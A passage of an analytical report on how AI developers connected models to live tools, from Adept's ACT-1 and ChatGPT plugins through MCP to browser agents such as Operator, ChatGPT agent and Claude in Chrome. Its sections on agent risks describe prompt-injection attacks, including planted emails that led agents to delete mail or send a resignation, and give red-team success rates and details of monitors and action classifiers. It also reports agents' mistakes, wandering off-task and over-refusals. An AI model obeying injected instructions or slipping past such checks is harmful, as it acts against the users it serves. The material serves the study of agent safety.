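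Nova Act has continued even though most of the team that built it has left Amazon. Luan left in February 2026, and three of the four founders who had come with him had already left, according to GeekWire. Amazon closed the San Francisco site in July, during wider job cuts, but GeekWire reported that Nova Act was still available and in use. It was also among the models Amazon was reportedly still developing while it scaled back others, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026).

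### How much a demonstration proves

The ACT-1 videos are good evidence of what Adept wanted to build. Adept said its goal was a model that could use every tool and website, and at least in public, it treated connecting the model as an engineering task that needed no justification. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about developers' commercial motives, since Adept's whole business depended on connecting its model.

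The videos are much weaker evidence that anyone ran a serious risk. Adept chose which clips to show, and a start-up that is hiring and will soon want more investment has good reason to make its model look as bold as possible. The worst likely outcome of the refrigerator task was an embarrassing email. A large developer with millions of users and more to lose might have handled the same model differently.

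Another, kinder explanation for Adept's silence about its reasons is that it considered the connection obviously harmless. The WebGPT researchers tied the burden of proof to capability, so by their standard Adept owed little extra explanation if ACT-1 was barely more capable than WebGPT. But Adept had also given its model the ability to change other people's records and write to strangers, so the burden should probably rise with access as well.

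It is also hard to give Adept much credit for restraint. It promised a staged deployment, and few people received the technology in the first two years. But Parmar had expected customers within months, which suggests that the delay came more from trouble making the product work than from caution, though the two are hard to tell apart from outside the company.

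## ChatGPT plugins (2023): connecting GPT-4 to outside services

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023. Nine days later it announced plugins, which let ChatGPT search the web, run code and use other companies' services. Adept had shown a model acting on websites in September 2022 but still had nothing on sale, whereas OpenAI could offer plugins to its existing subscribers.

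OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), gives three reasons for adding them: users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT launched, the model's information was limited to its training data, which for GPT-4 ended in September 2021, and it could only produce text. OpenAI compared plugins to "eyes and ears" and said they could also take "safe, constrained actions" when a user explicitly asked. The announcement names WebGPT as an inspiration and lists Jacob Hilton, who had defended WebGPT on LessWrong, as a contributor.

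### How a plugin worked

To offer a plugin, a company needed an API, which lets other programs send requests to the company's servers. It then wrote two files. The first, a manifest, gave the plugin's name, a contact address, a link to the API's documentation and two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. In OpenAI's sample plugin, a to-do list, the description for people was "Manages your TODOs!" and the one for the model was "An app for managing a user's TODOs". The second file, in a standard format called OpenAPI, listed the requests the servers would accept.

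Users chose their plugins at the start of a conversation, and ChatGPT added the documentation for those plugins to the text the model received. When the model wrote a request to a plugin, ChatGPT sent it to the plugin company's server and added the reply to the conversation. Users did not have to name the plugin. MIT Sloan, the business school, told its ChatGPT users that the model would decide whether to use one, and that they could enable up to three at a time.

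In the Lucia's example, the application's owner described the tools. With plugins, an outside company wrote the model a description of how to use its service, and its servers sent the replies. A dishonest or hacked company could therefore give the model instructions through either the description or the replies. MIT Sloan advised caution when a plugin required an account with another company, because OpenAI had not directly verified these services.

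### Why Zapier mattered most

OpenAI launched with twelve partners:

- Expedia and KAYAK, for travel
- OpenTable, for restaurants
- Instacart, Klarna and Shopify, for shopping
- Slack, for workplace messages
- FiscalNote, for legal and policy information
- Speak, for language learning
- Milo, for family organisation
- Wolfram, for calculation
- Zapier, for connecting to other apps

Most of these plugins gave the model access to one company's service. Zapier sells software that passes information and commands between other companies' apps, so its plugin gave ChatGPT access to those apps too. According to *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* (2023), a newsletter, ChatGPT could use it to perform more than 50,000 actions, including searches, updates and writing, in over 5,000 apps. Users had to connect their accounts first, but someone who used Zapier for work might well have already connected their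 email, calendar and customer records.

OpenAI's first group of plugins already gave GPT-4 access to the user's logged-in accounts, the fifth of the six levels of access described earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, singled out Zapier as the alarming one.

### Strict limits on OpenAI's own tools

OpenAI itself built the web browser, which resembled WebGPT's. It handled only text and searched through Bing. It could send only GET requests, so it could read a page but not submit a form. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction reduced some risks without eliminating them. OpenAI also ran the browser separately from its other systems and limited how much traffic the browser could send to a site. The browser followed robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages.

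OpenAI's code interpreter let the model write and run Python programs on files the user had uploaded. The programs ran in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI admitted that this made the tool less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

The announcement sets no comparable limit on plugins from other companies. OpenAI described them as a "safety-first" way to connect its models to the outside world, and mentioned measures to restrict risky behaviour without saying what they were. ChatGPT's browser could not fill in the booking form on Lucia's website, but with the right Zapier connection the model could email the restaurant. Mowshowitz pointed out that anyone who ran into the limits on the browser or the code interpreter could use a different plugin.

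Connecting the model through APIs can reasonably be defended as a way to limit what it can do. An API accepts only the requests its owner has chosen to support, while a browser that can submit forms can do so on almost any website. OpenTable could let the model look up tables and do nothing else, much as WebGPT's developers had relied on a short list of commands. This defence works for most of the twelve partners, but not for the one offering 50,000 actions.

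### What the red-teamers found

Before launching plugins, OpenAI asked red-teamers from inside and outside the company to attack them to find weaknesses. They found that without safeguards, plugins could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information sent to them.

This was more candid than anything Adept had published about ACT-1, but OpenAI did not report how often the attacks worked or whether they still worked after it added safeguards. Mowshowitz took the passage to mean that the testers had found a great many problems and OpenAI was trying to reduce them. He also passed on a claim that people had found more than 80 unannounced plugins by deleting part of a request to OpenAI's servers, and could use them because the only checks ran on the user's own computer. If that is true, OpenAI made an elementary mistake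 in a product it said it had designed with "safety as a core principle".

OpenAI gave the red-teamers' findings as one reason for releasing plugins gradually, starting with a small number of developers and subscribers from a waitlist. Only seven weeks later, it began giving browsing and more than 70 plugins to every subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, the paid plan, according to a company post quoted in Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything* (2023). In its notes for that day, OpenAI explained how to turn the features on but did not mention what it had learned from the first group.

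### Browsing withdrawn, plugins retired

The 2023 dates below are from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and those for 2024 are from a notice that Zapier sent its own users.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | Released GPT-4 in ChatGPT |
| 23 March 2023 | Announced plugins and opened a waitlist |
| 12 May 2023 | Began giving all Plus subscribers browsing and plugins, as a beta |
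| 3 July 2023 | Turned browsing off |
| 6 July 2023 | Began giving all Plus subscribers the code interpreter |
| 27 September 2023 | Brought browsing back for Plus subscribers |
| 17 October 2023 | Took browsing out of beta |
| 6 November 2023 | Introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT |
| 19 March 2024 | Stopped new conversations with plugins |
| 9 April 2024 | Ended existing conversations with plugins |

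OpenAI turned browsing off mainly for the sake of publishers, because a user who asked for the full text of a web page could sometimes get it. In a post that Digital Trends (2023) reproduced, OpenAI said it wanted to "do right by content owners". Fortune (2023) reported that the feature had bypassed paywalls and privacy settings. Although browsing could only read, OpenAI's release notes record no interruption to the third-party plugins that could act. Browsing was off for about twelve weeks. OpenAI treated its return as a routine product update and, as Fortune noted, announced it on social media without writing a blog post.

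Plugins ended for a different reason. In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly said they had not yet found product-market fit, meaning not enough people wanted them. Willison (2023) agreed from experience. He used browsing and the code interpreter every day, but had not made a habit of using any third-party plugin. He is only one programmer, but the two tools he kept using had the strictest limits.

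The GPTs that OpenAI introduced in November could also call outside services, through a feature called actions. Vumetric's *OpenAI confirms it's not killing off ChatGPT plugins for now* (2023) reported that an OpenAI employee had hinted that plugins would eventually become actions. OpenAI later closed plugins and replaced them with actions, citing the popularity of GPTs.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

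OpenAI has since changed the name several times. In 2025 it introduced connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and that December it renamed them apps, as Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT App Directory and Opens Apps SDK in Preview* explained. In July 2026 it replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory, bringing back the name "plugins" for tools that combine connections to apps with reusable instructions. OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs, and its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date.

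The more important change was a common standard. A company that built a plugin in 2023 built it for ChatGPT. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules that any AI product and any outside service can follow. The service runs a program called an MCP server, which describes its tools to the AI product and answers the model's requests. A plugin did much the same, but one MCP server can work with many products. Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, describes a server his company sells that gives both ChatGPT and Claude the same 47 tools for a shared Gmail inbox.

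OpenAI adopted MCP in 2025, and in December of that year Anthropic donated it to a new body under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. David Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, listed Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it. He reported over 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits, which are ready-made code for building MCP connections.

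*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) put the figure at over 400 million by July 2026. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reported the latest number that November. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* supports that number with a separate count of more than 650 million downloads in 30 days for the Python and TypeScript kits alone. These numbers are a poor guide to how many people use MCP, because automated systems often download the same kit again each time they build a program.

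Counts of tool calls are more informative. Claude was handling over 1.2 billion calls a month through MCP-compatible connections in early 2026, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that MCP calls in ChatGPT in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. The foundation did not give the January number, which may have been very small.

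The number of connectors has also grown quickly. Anthropic's directory listed over 950 MCP servers in July 2026, and Faisal counted more than 10,000 connectors for Claude in November, though the two counts may not cover the same thing. In September, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic centraliza la publicación de plugins para Claude en un nuevo portal* (2026), Anthropic opened a new submission portal that checks connectors automatically and by default publishes them with a "Community" label. Anthropic may review a connector further before labelling it "Verified". Automatic checks probably account for some of the increase, since Anthropic could hardly have reviewed thousands of connectors by hand in four months.

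Users now have more control over what a connected model does. Timms lists settings for ChatGPT that range from asking before every action to never asking, and says the plugins of 2023 had broad access once installed. He sells a current plugin, so he has some interest in the comparison. ChatGPT's restaurant feature, which OpenAI added in August 2026, is similar to the Lucia's example. It shows available tables from OpenTable and two other services, and the user books one by selecting a time. But since late August, a change in a connected app, such as a new email in Gmail, has been able to start a task in ChatGPT without a new message from the user.

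### "API access already allows it"

Mowshowitz disliked the launch, but he also set out the main argument for not worrying about it. OpenAI already sold access to its models through an API, so any programmer could write a script that connected the model to a website or an inbox and ran it in a loop. If GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, the danger came with the API, and plugins merely saved people some work. Auto-GPT, an agent that a programmer built on the same API that spring, shows that the argument was right about what programmers could build.

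Mowshowitz then gave four ways plugins might still add risk. One was that they made connected models easier to use. Someone who writes a script to connect GPT-4 to their inbox probably knows what the model can access, but a subscriber who clicks "Install" may not. In 2023 this mattered less than he might have feared, because few people found the plugins useful. It matters more now because people make billions of tool calls through chat products, most of which they would presumably never have programmed themselves.

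He also expected more people to build connections because OpenAI had made it easier and more rewarding, and they clearly have. OpenAI went from 12 partners to more than 70 plugins in seven weeks. Building for ChatGPT also lets a company reach customers it could not reach with a private script.

Mowshowitz also replied that OpenAI had trained the model to use plugins. He had assumed that it was just giving an ordinary model instructions about them, until he read a post by Wolfram saying that ChatGPT had been taught when to call its plugin. OpenAI's release notes likewise describe "an experimental model that knows when and how to use external plugins". An outside programmer could not easily have reproduced that training. But people soon got the same plugins working with other models, including Claude, so the training seems to have made tool use more reliable rather than made it possible. Mowshowitz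 himself doubted that it was a fundamental change.

His remaining worry was that everyone would get into bad habits. This is hard to measure, but OpenAI provided a small example in September 2026, when it changed the default for new connections to users' health data. Unless users have changed their settings, ChatGPT can now use that data without asking each time, though it still asks before sensitive actions such as emailing it to someone. OpenAI justified the change by saying that more than 70% of users had already chosen not to be asked. The change may be sensible, but it shows how users' habits can become a reason for a looser default. Developers who accept the API argument can become less cautious in a similar way, because each new kind of access looks like a small step from the one before.

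Plugins had one safety advantage over private scripts. When browsing went wrong in July 2023, OpenAI could turn it off for every subscriber at once. If the same fault had appeared in thousands of private scripts, OpenAI could have cut off the scripts' access to the model but could not have removed only their browsing tools.

The argument is right about what a determined programmer could do, but it doesn't account well for what millions of other people would do. Most of the added risk came from ordinary users, who were unlikely to build an agent but might connect their email if ChatGPT offered to.

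Some commenters on Mowshowitz's post thought AI safety advocates were partly to blame. One wrote that the advocates had spent years explaining why boxing would fail, then complained when OpenAI did not try it. Nobody can know whether a campaign to keep GPT-4 offline would have worked, but a smaller request might have had a chance, because OpenAI had already accepted partial boxing for its browser and code interpreter. Advocates could have asked OpenAI to launch only the plugins that looked things up, and to hold back those that could send or change anything until it had shown that its safeguards stopped the red-teamers' attacks. Timms recalls that the plugins of 2023 mostly fetched information, so most of them could probably still have launched.

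## Browser agents (2024 to 2026): Claude, Operator and ChatGPT agent

Browser agents work through the same web pages that people use, so unlike ChatGPT plugins, they don't depend on a company having an API and building the connection. Adept demonstrated this with ACT-1 in 2022 but never released its browser assistant to the public. In October 2024 Anthropic gave developers a model that could operate a computer, and OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025. By October 2026 both companies had agents that could act in a user's own Chrome browser, on sites where the user was already logged in.

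Both companies described prompt injection as a risk when they launched these products, and from 2025 they published how often attacks worked. Those figures show roughly how much risk the companies accepted each time they widened access. We had no way to estimate this for plugins.

### How a model operates a screen

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the current guide for programmers, lists 17 actions that a model can request in computer use, including screenshot, left_click, type, scroll and zoom. Booking a table through the website for Lucia's might go like this:

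1. The application sends the model the user's request and the list of actions. The model asks for a screenshot.
2. The application captures the screen and returns the image, which shows the booking page with an empty box for the date.
3. The model replies with an action and a position, such as left_click at (640, 60). The first number counts pixels from the left edge of the image, and the second counts from the top.
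4. The application moves the cursor to that point and clicks.
5. The model asks the application to type the date and take another screenshot, which shows whether the date appeared in the box.
6. The loop continues until the model replies without requesting an action or the application reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

The model's coordinates refer to the screenshot, not the screen. If the application halved the screenshot's height and width before sending it, it has to double the coordinates, so a click at (640, 60) becomes one at (1280, 120). The model must also measure distances in an image well. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* calls training Claude to count pixels accurately "critical".

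Because the model receives a series of still images, it can miss a notification that appears only briefly. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes carries on without checking that an action worked. Newer versions can return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. This saves time, but one reply might complete a whole booking, so Anthropic tells programmers who want human approval to ask for it before each action in the batch.

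Browser agents are attractive because they can use a website without its owner having to do anything. The drawback is that the model receives all the text on the screen. OpenTable's API returns information about tables, but a screenshot of a web page can also include adverts, reviews and anything else that strangers have put there.

### Anthropic's beta for developers

Anthropic first released computer use as a public beta for developers, who supplied the computer and decided what Claude could reach. Claude's access therefore ranged from a single offline program to a browser logged in to every account the user had.

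The model completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work. People generally score 70 to 75%, and the next-best system of its kind scored 7.7%. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one of the recordings and lost the footage. In another, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

For safety reasons, Anthropic did not let Claude access the internet during training, so Yudkowsky and Soares were right in this case that developers keep models offline in training. Anthropic trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. This result suggests that a norm against live access in training, which Habryka might have welcomed in the WebGPT debate, would have been less of a handicap than its opponents feared,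 at least for a model at this level.

Anthropic gave two reasons for releasing computer use. The first was that much work happens on computers, and a model that can use existing software does not need custom tools for each program. The second was that it was better to start while models were still too weak to pose catastrophic risks, so that Anthropic could deal with safety problems before the risks grew. Hilton had defended WebGPT with much the same argument. It is a good reason to start early, but it does not justify giving more people access before the problems are fixed.

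Anthropic named prompt injection as one of those problems and advised developers to take precautions, but did not publish how often such attacks succeeded. With a US election approaching, it also monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web addresses and using government websites.

### Was Operator delayed?

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024, updated January 2025) cited a report by The Information that worries about prompt injection had delayed OpenAI's agent. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had recently criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards, saying OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same.

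The report is plausible, but a long delay would have to have come before mid-November, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to release Operator in January. OpenAI released it on 23 January. Zaremba worked for OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, so his criticism is not neutral evidence, but OpenAI did publish much more about its safeguards at launch than Anthropic had three months earlier.

### Operator: a browser on OpenAI's computers

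Operator controlled a browser that ran on OpenAI's computers, not the user's. OpenAI released it as a research preview, which Willison noted was for subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan. Users could ask it to order groceries, book restaurants or buy tickets, and could watch it work.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report published at launch, considers three sources of harm: users who ask for something harmful, mistakes by the model, and websites that attack the model. To measure mistakes, OpenAI tested the model without its safeguards on 100 typical tasks. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

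OpenAI's main protection against such errors was to make Operator ask before changing anything important. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes instructions that the researcher Johann Rehberger extracted from the product. They told Operator to ask for confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, deletion, appointment or message, but not before intermediate steps like adding something to a shopping cart. At Lucia's, it could search for tables and fill in the form without asking, but it had to ask before pressing the final button.

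In a test of 607 tasks in 20 categories, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that required it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That estimate seems optimistic for daily use, because it depends on people reading each request, and people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

OpenAI also had Operator refuse some tasks altogether, including bank transactions, buying or selling shares, and certain high-stakes decisions. It refused 94% of such tasks in a test with artificial examples. It refused 97% of tasks involving illegal activities and purchases. But it also wrongly refused harmless requests more often than GPT-4o, the model it was built on, scoring 55% on a standard test for this, compared with GPT-4o's 90%. On email sites and other sensitive pages, "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user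 became inactive or left the page.

### How well Operator resisted attacks

OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that had each fooled an earlier version of the model. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time without safeguards, 47% when the model was given instructions as a safeguard, and 23% against the final model, which had further training. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

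A separate monitor watched the screen and paused Operator if it detected an attack. It caught all but one of 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. That was a fast response, but it also shows how much a good score depends on having seen the attack before. The red-teaming was limited too, because OpenAI told testers to avoid causing real harm and some used mock websites. OpenAI acknowledged that they might have missed the worst cases.

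Willison reported in February 2025 that an outside researcher had got Operator to leak private data from a site where the user was logged in. Willison was also nervous that Operator kept users logged in between sessions by default.

OpenAI checked whether a browser made the model more dangerous in other ways. On a website that rents out powerful computers, Operator reached the last step of the payment process in 60% of attempts. In all ten attempts on a DNA supplier's website, it used login details it had been given to reach the upload page. But it was poor at copying long strings of letters from a screen and completed only 1% of the biology tasks overall, so OpenAI rated the risk low. As with WebGPT, the safety case relied partly on the model being weak, which will stop being true as models improve.

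### ChatGPT agent: more tools and more users

OpenAI moved Operator to a stronger model, o3, in May 2025. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with a text browser, a terminal for running code and connectors to services such as Gmail, all on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI offered it to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, most of them with 40 messages a month, and kept the Operator site open for only a few more weeks (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). Users could also schedule a completed task to repeat unattended, such as a report every Monday morning.

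OpenAI admitted that the extra tools and wider audience raised the "overall risk profile", even with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT agent with both versions of Operator. In this table a higher figure is better, so 67% means the model failed a third of the tests.

| Test | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
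| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Does not leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Does not go and fetch private data to leak | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent did worse than its immediate predecessor on four of the five measures, including both kinds of data theft, even though it could reach more private data. The injection scores are for the model alone, without the monitors and other protections around it, and most of those scenarios came from red-teamers looking for weaknesses. In a separate test, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction. Still, the table does not support assuming that a developer's newer agent is safer.

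OpenAI compensated partly by restricting the tools. The terminal could send only GET requests, to download images and certain datasets. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was off, so an attacker could not steal data from it. Watch mode still applied on email and banking sites. OpenAI said it might revisit all three limits and would keep adjusting how much oversight users had to provide.

Developers at OpenAI described how they trained the agent in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. They gave the model tasks and tools, let it experiment on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, and rewarded it according to the result. Casey Chu, one of the developers, compared this to locking the model in a room. The Decoder did not report whether the machines could reach the live web, though Chu's comparison suggests they were isolated.

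### Whose browser, and whose logins?

An agent in a remote browser starts without the user's logins, so users had to take over and sign in before ChatGPT agent could use an account through its browser. OpenAI said it did not collect anything typed during a takeover, so the model never saw the password. Users therefore granted access one site at a time, although a site might keep them signed in until they deleted the browsing data. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, a page in a catalogue of agent products, adds that the agent put a digital signature on every web request so websites could recognise it.

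An agent in the user's own browser starts with whatever logins the browser already has. This is much more convenient than running the agent on an outside computer, and it lets the agent reach internal company systems that the outside computer might not be able to open. But users must remember to take access away instead of choosing to give it. A hostile page may be equally likely to fool the model in either design, but a successful attack in the user's own browser can reach more, including, for many people, their email and work accounts.

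### Claude in Chrome, from pilot to general release

*Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced in August 2025 that Anthropic would test an extension for the user's own browser with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. The company wanted trusted testers whose set-ups were not sensitive, and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. Users could withdraw Claude's access to individual sites, and Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked Claude from sites offering financial services, adult content or pirated material.

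Before the pilot, Anthropic tested Claude on 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios, using an experimental "autonomous mode" in which Claude asked for fewer approvals. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one attack, an email asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's email without checking. The same attack failed once the new safeguards were in place. A smaller test used attacks that a person would probably not notice, such as hidden form fields and instructions in a tab's title.

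Anthropic said it wanted the percentages "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available. It expanded access to every Max subscriber on 24 November 2025 and to the other paid plans on 18 December. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which Anthropic published with the November expansion, reported an attack success rate of about 1% against the company's new model, Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker was a program that combined and adapted known techniques, with 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic wrote that 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

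The extension left beta in August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results from a new test with stronger attacks by professional red-teamers. Anthropic had retired the original test because its newer models resisted every attack in it.

| Date | Attacks and model | Safeguards around the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Without new safeguards | 23.6% |
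| August 2025 | The same cases | With new safeguards | 11.2% |
| August 2025 | Four browser-specific attack types | Without new safeguards | 35.7% |
| August 2025 | The same four types | With new safeguards | 0% |
| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, Opus 4.5 | Those at the beta launch | About 1% |
| August 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks, Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| August 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks, Opus 4.5 | Strongest from November 2025 | 16.7% |
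| August 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks, Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| August 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Current | 0% |
| August 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks, Fable 5 | Current | 0.3% |

Anthropic changed the attacks between tests, so the table doesn't show a steady fall from 23.6% to zero. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded about 1% of the time in November 2025, when Anthropic expanded access, and 16.7% of the time when the company later tried stronger attacks against it with the best safeguards of that time. The tests also used different settings and graders, but the gap is too large to ignore. The 1% figure measured how well the product resisted the attacks Anthropic had in November 2025, and it was a poor guide to how the product would do against better ones.

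The comparisons within the newer test are more convincing. Without safeguards, Opus 5 resisted far more attacks than Opus 4.5, and the current safeguards stopped nearly all the rest. Anthropic says the successful attacks on Fable 5 were all low severity. On a help page, Anthropic also claims a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, an intermediate model, but that figure comes from an internal test that combined known techniques, so it is not comparable with these.

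### Removing the routine approvals

Anthropic now uses two main checks besides Claude's training. Detectors scan each page or email for signs of an attack and warn Claude to be suspicious. A classifier (a separate model that sorts safe actions from unsafe ones) then compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that do not match.

The second check can work even when the attack goes unrecognised. If someone asks Claude to draft replies and it tries to forward their email because of a hidden instruction, the forwarding is suspicious however persuasive the instruction was. The check works less well when the user's request is vague. OpenAI advises users not to tell an agent to review their email and take "whatever action is needed", and a request like that would give a classifier little to compare the agent's actions with.

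Because of these checks, Claude in Chrome now approves by default any action it classifies as safe, although users can switch back to manual approval. Subscribers to every paid plan had been able to use the extension since December, so the main change when it became generally available in August was how much it could do without the user's approval. In 2025 Anthropic had not recommended autonomous mode.

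The new default may be safer for users who approved every request without reading it, but it is probably less safe for those who read each one. Anthropic's figures do not compare the two groups.

### What a small success rate means over many pages

Suppose that each hostile page has a probability p of taking control of the agent. The chance that the agent resists one page is 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it resists n pages in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is:

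1 − (1 − p)^n

With Anthropic's November 2025 rate of 1% and 100 hostile pages, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The same calculation for three of the published rates gives:

| Success rate per hostile page | 1 page | 10 pages | 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% (August 2025 pilot) | 11.2% | 70% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% (November 2025 beta) | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.3% (Fable 5, August 2026) | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% |

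Anthropic's tests included only hostile pages, so these numbers measure what happens when an attack reaches the model, not how often an ordinary user encounters one. Someone who uses an agent for a company dashboard might not encounter a hostile page all year.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful, and its 63% could be too high or too low. If 1% of attacks always worked and the rest never did, 100 copies of a randomly chosen attack would all work or all fail, so the chance of any success would still be 1%. But a real attacker can subscribe to the product, try different attacks until one works, and put only that one on their pages. The success rate might then be close to 100% until the developer fixed the weakness.

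The average number of successful attacks is easier to estimate, because it equals n × p whether or not the outcomes are independent. If a million users each met one hostile page and the rate were 0.3%, 3,000 attacks would succeed on average. But because everybody uses the same few models, there could be none for months and then many in one day.

A measured rate of zero also needs careful interpretation, because the true rate may be higher. For Fable 5's rate to round to 0.3%, roughly 300 or more attacks must have reached it. If 300 independent attacks also reached Opus 5 and none succeeded, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all 300 would fail (0.99^300).

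### Comet, Atlas and the browser agents now on sale

Other companies had already put AI in the browser when Anthropic began its pilot. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* listed Google's Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, and Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, as competitors. According to a forum summary of a press report, *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, an attack on Comet could start password recovery for the user's Gmail account, and Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. This secondhand account is weak evidence about Comet, but the attack illustrates the risk of giving an agent access to someone's email.

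OpenAI released a browser, Atlas, in October 2025. Unlike Operator, its agent worked inside the user's everyday browser, with the same logins. OpenAI offered a logged-out mode and recommended it for tasks that did not need an account.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a language model to attack the agent. The attacker could try an injection in a simulation, read the agent's reasoning and improve the attack before using it. In one example, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, but said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

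OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called this a reshuffle more than a retreat, since OpenAI was moving the agent into its desktop app. In October, OpenAI upgraded its Chrome extension to let ChatGPT fill in forms and send messages on sites where the user was signed in, such as Gmail. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reported that the extension was available on all ChatGPT plans and that the Chrome Web Store listed about 7 million users. Less than two years after starting with a separate browser for a small group, OpenAI was offering all its users much the same design as Anthropic's.

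Developers can still buy computer use from Anthropic to build their own agents. In July 2025 OpenAI advised against using ChatGPT agent for critical tasks, but it is now also selling computer use for more sensitive work. On 16 November 2026, its *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced computer-use agents that work across healthcare software.

### Releasing a product with a known weakness

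The developers' best argument for browser agents is that much software has no API. Anthropic gives internal dashboards, old systems and suppliers' portals as examples. An employee who copies figures between two of these all day would benefit from an agent that can use the screen, and nobody is likely to build a connector for an old stock-control program that only one company uses. Anthropic also argued in 2025 that work on the safety of browser agents was urgent because the agents were "inevitable" and other companies were already releasing them.

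Critics argue that the companies released products with a weakness they knew about and could not fix. Willison (2025) called the pilot's 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate", while acknowledging that the figure applied to autonomous mode. He found it hard to imagine that releasing such agents without completely reliable protection could be a good idea.

Willison had a good reason to ask for completely reliable protection, though that is a very high standard and email does not meet it either, since people fall for scams every day. An attacker can search for the one message in nine that works and send it to everyone, so an average attack success rate of 11.2% gives little protection. His criticism was strongest against the release to all paid plans in late 2025, which relied on safeguards that stronger attacks would defeat about one time in six. The earlier pilot, with 1,000 volunteers who had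 read the warnings, was a reasonable way to learn.

It is less persuasive against Claude in Chrome as of August 2026, if Anthropic's figures hold up outside its own tests. Those figures may not apply to other companies' agents. That month, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat. It failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, which is how an attack would reach a browser agent.

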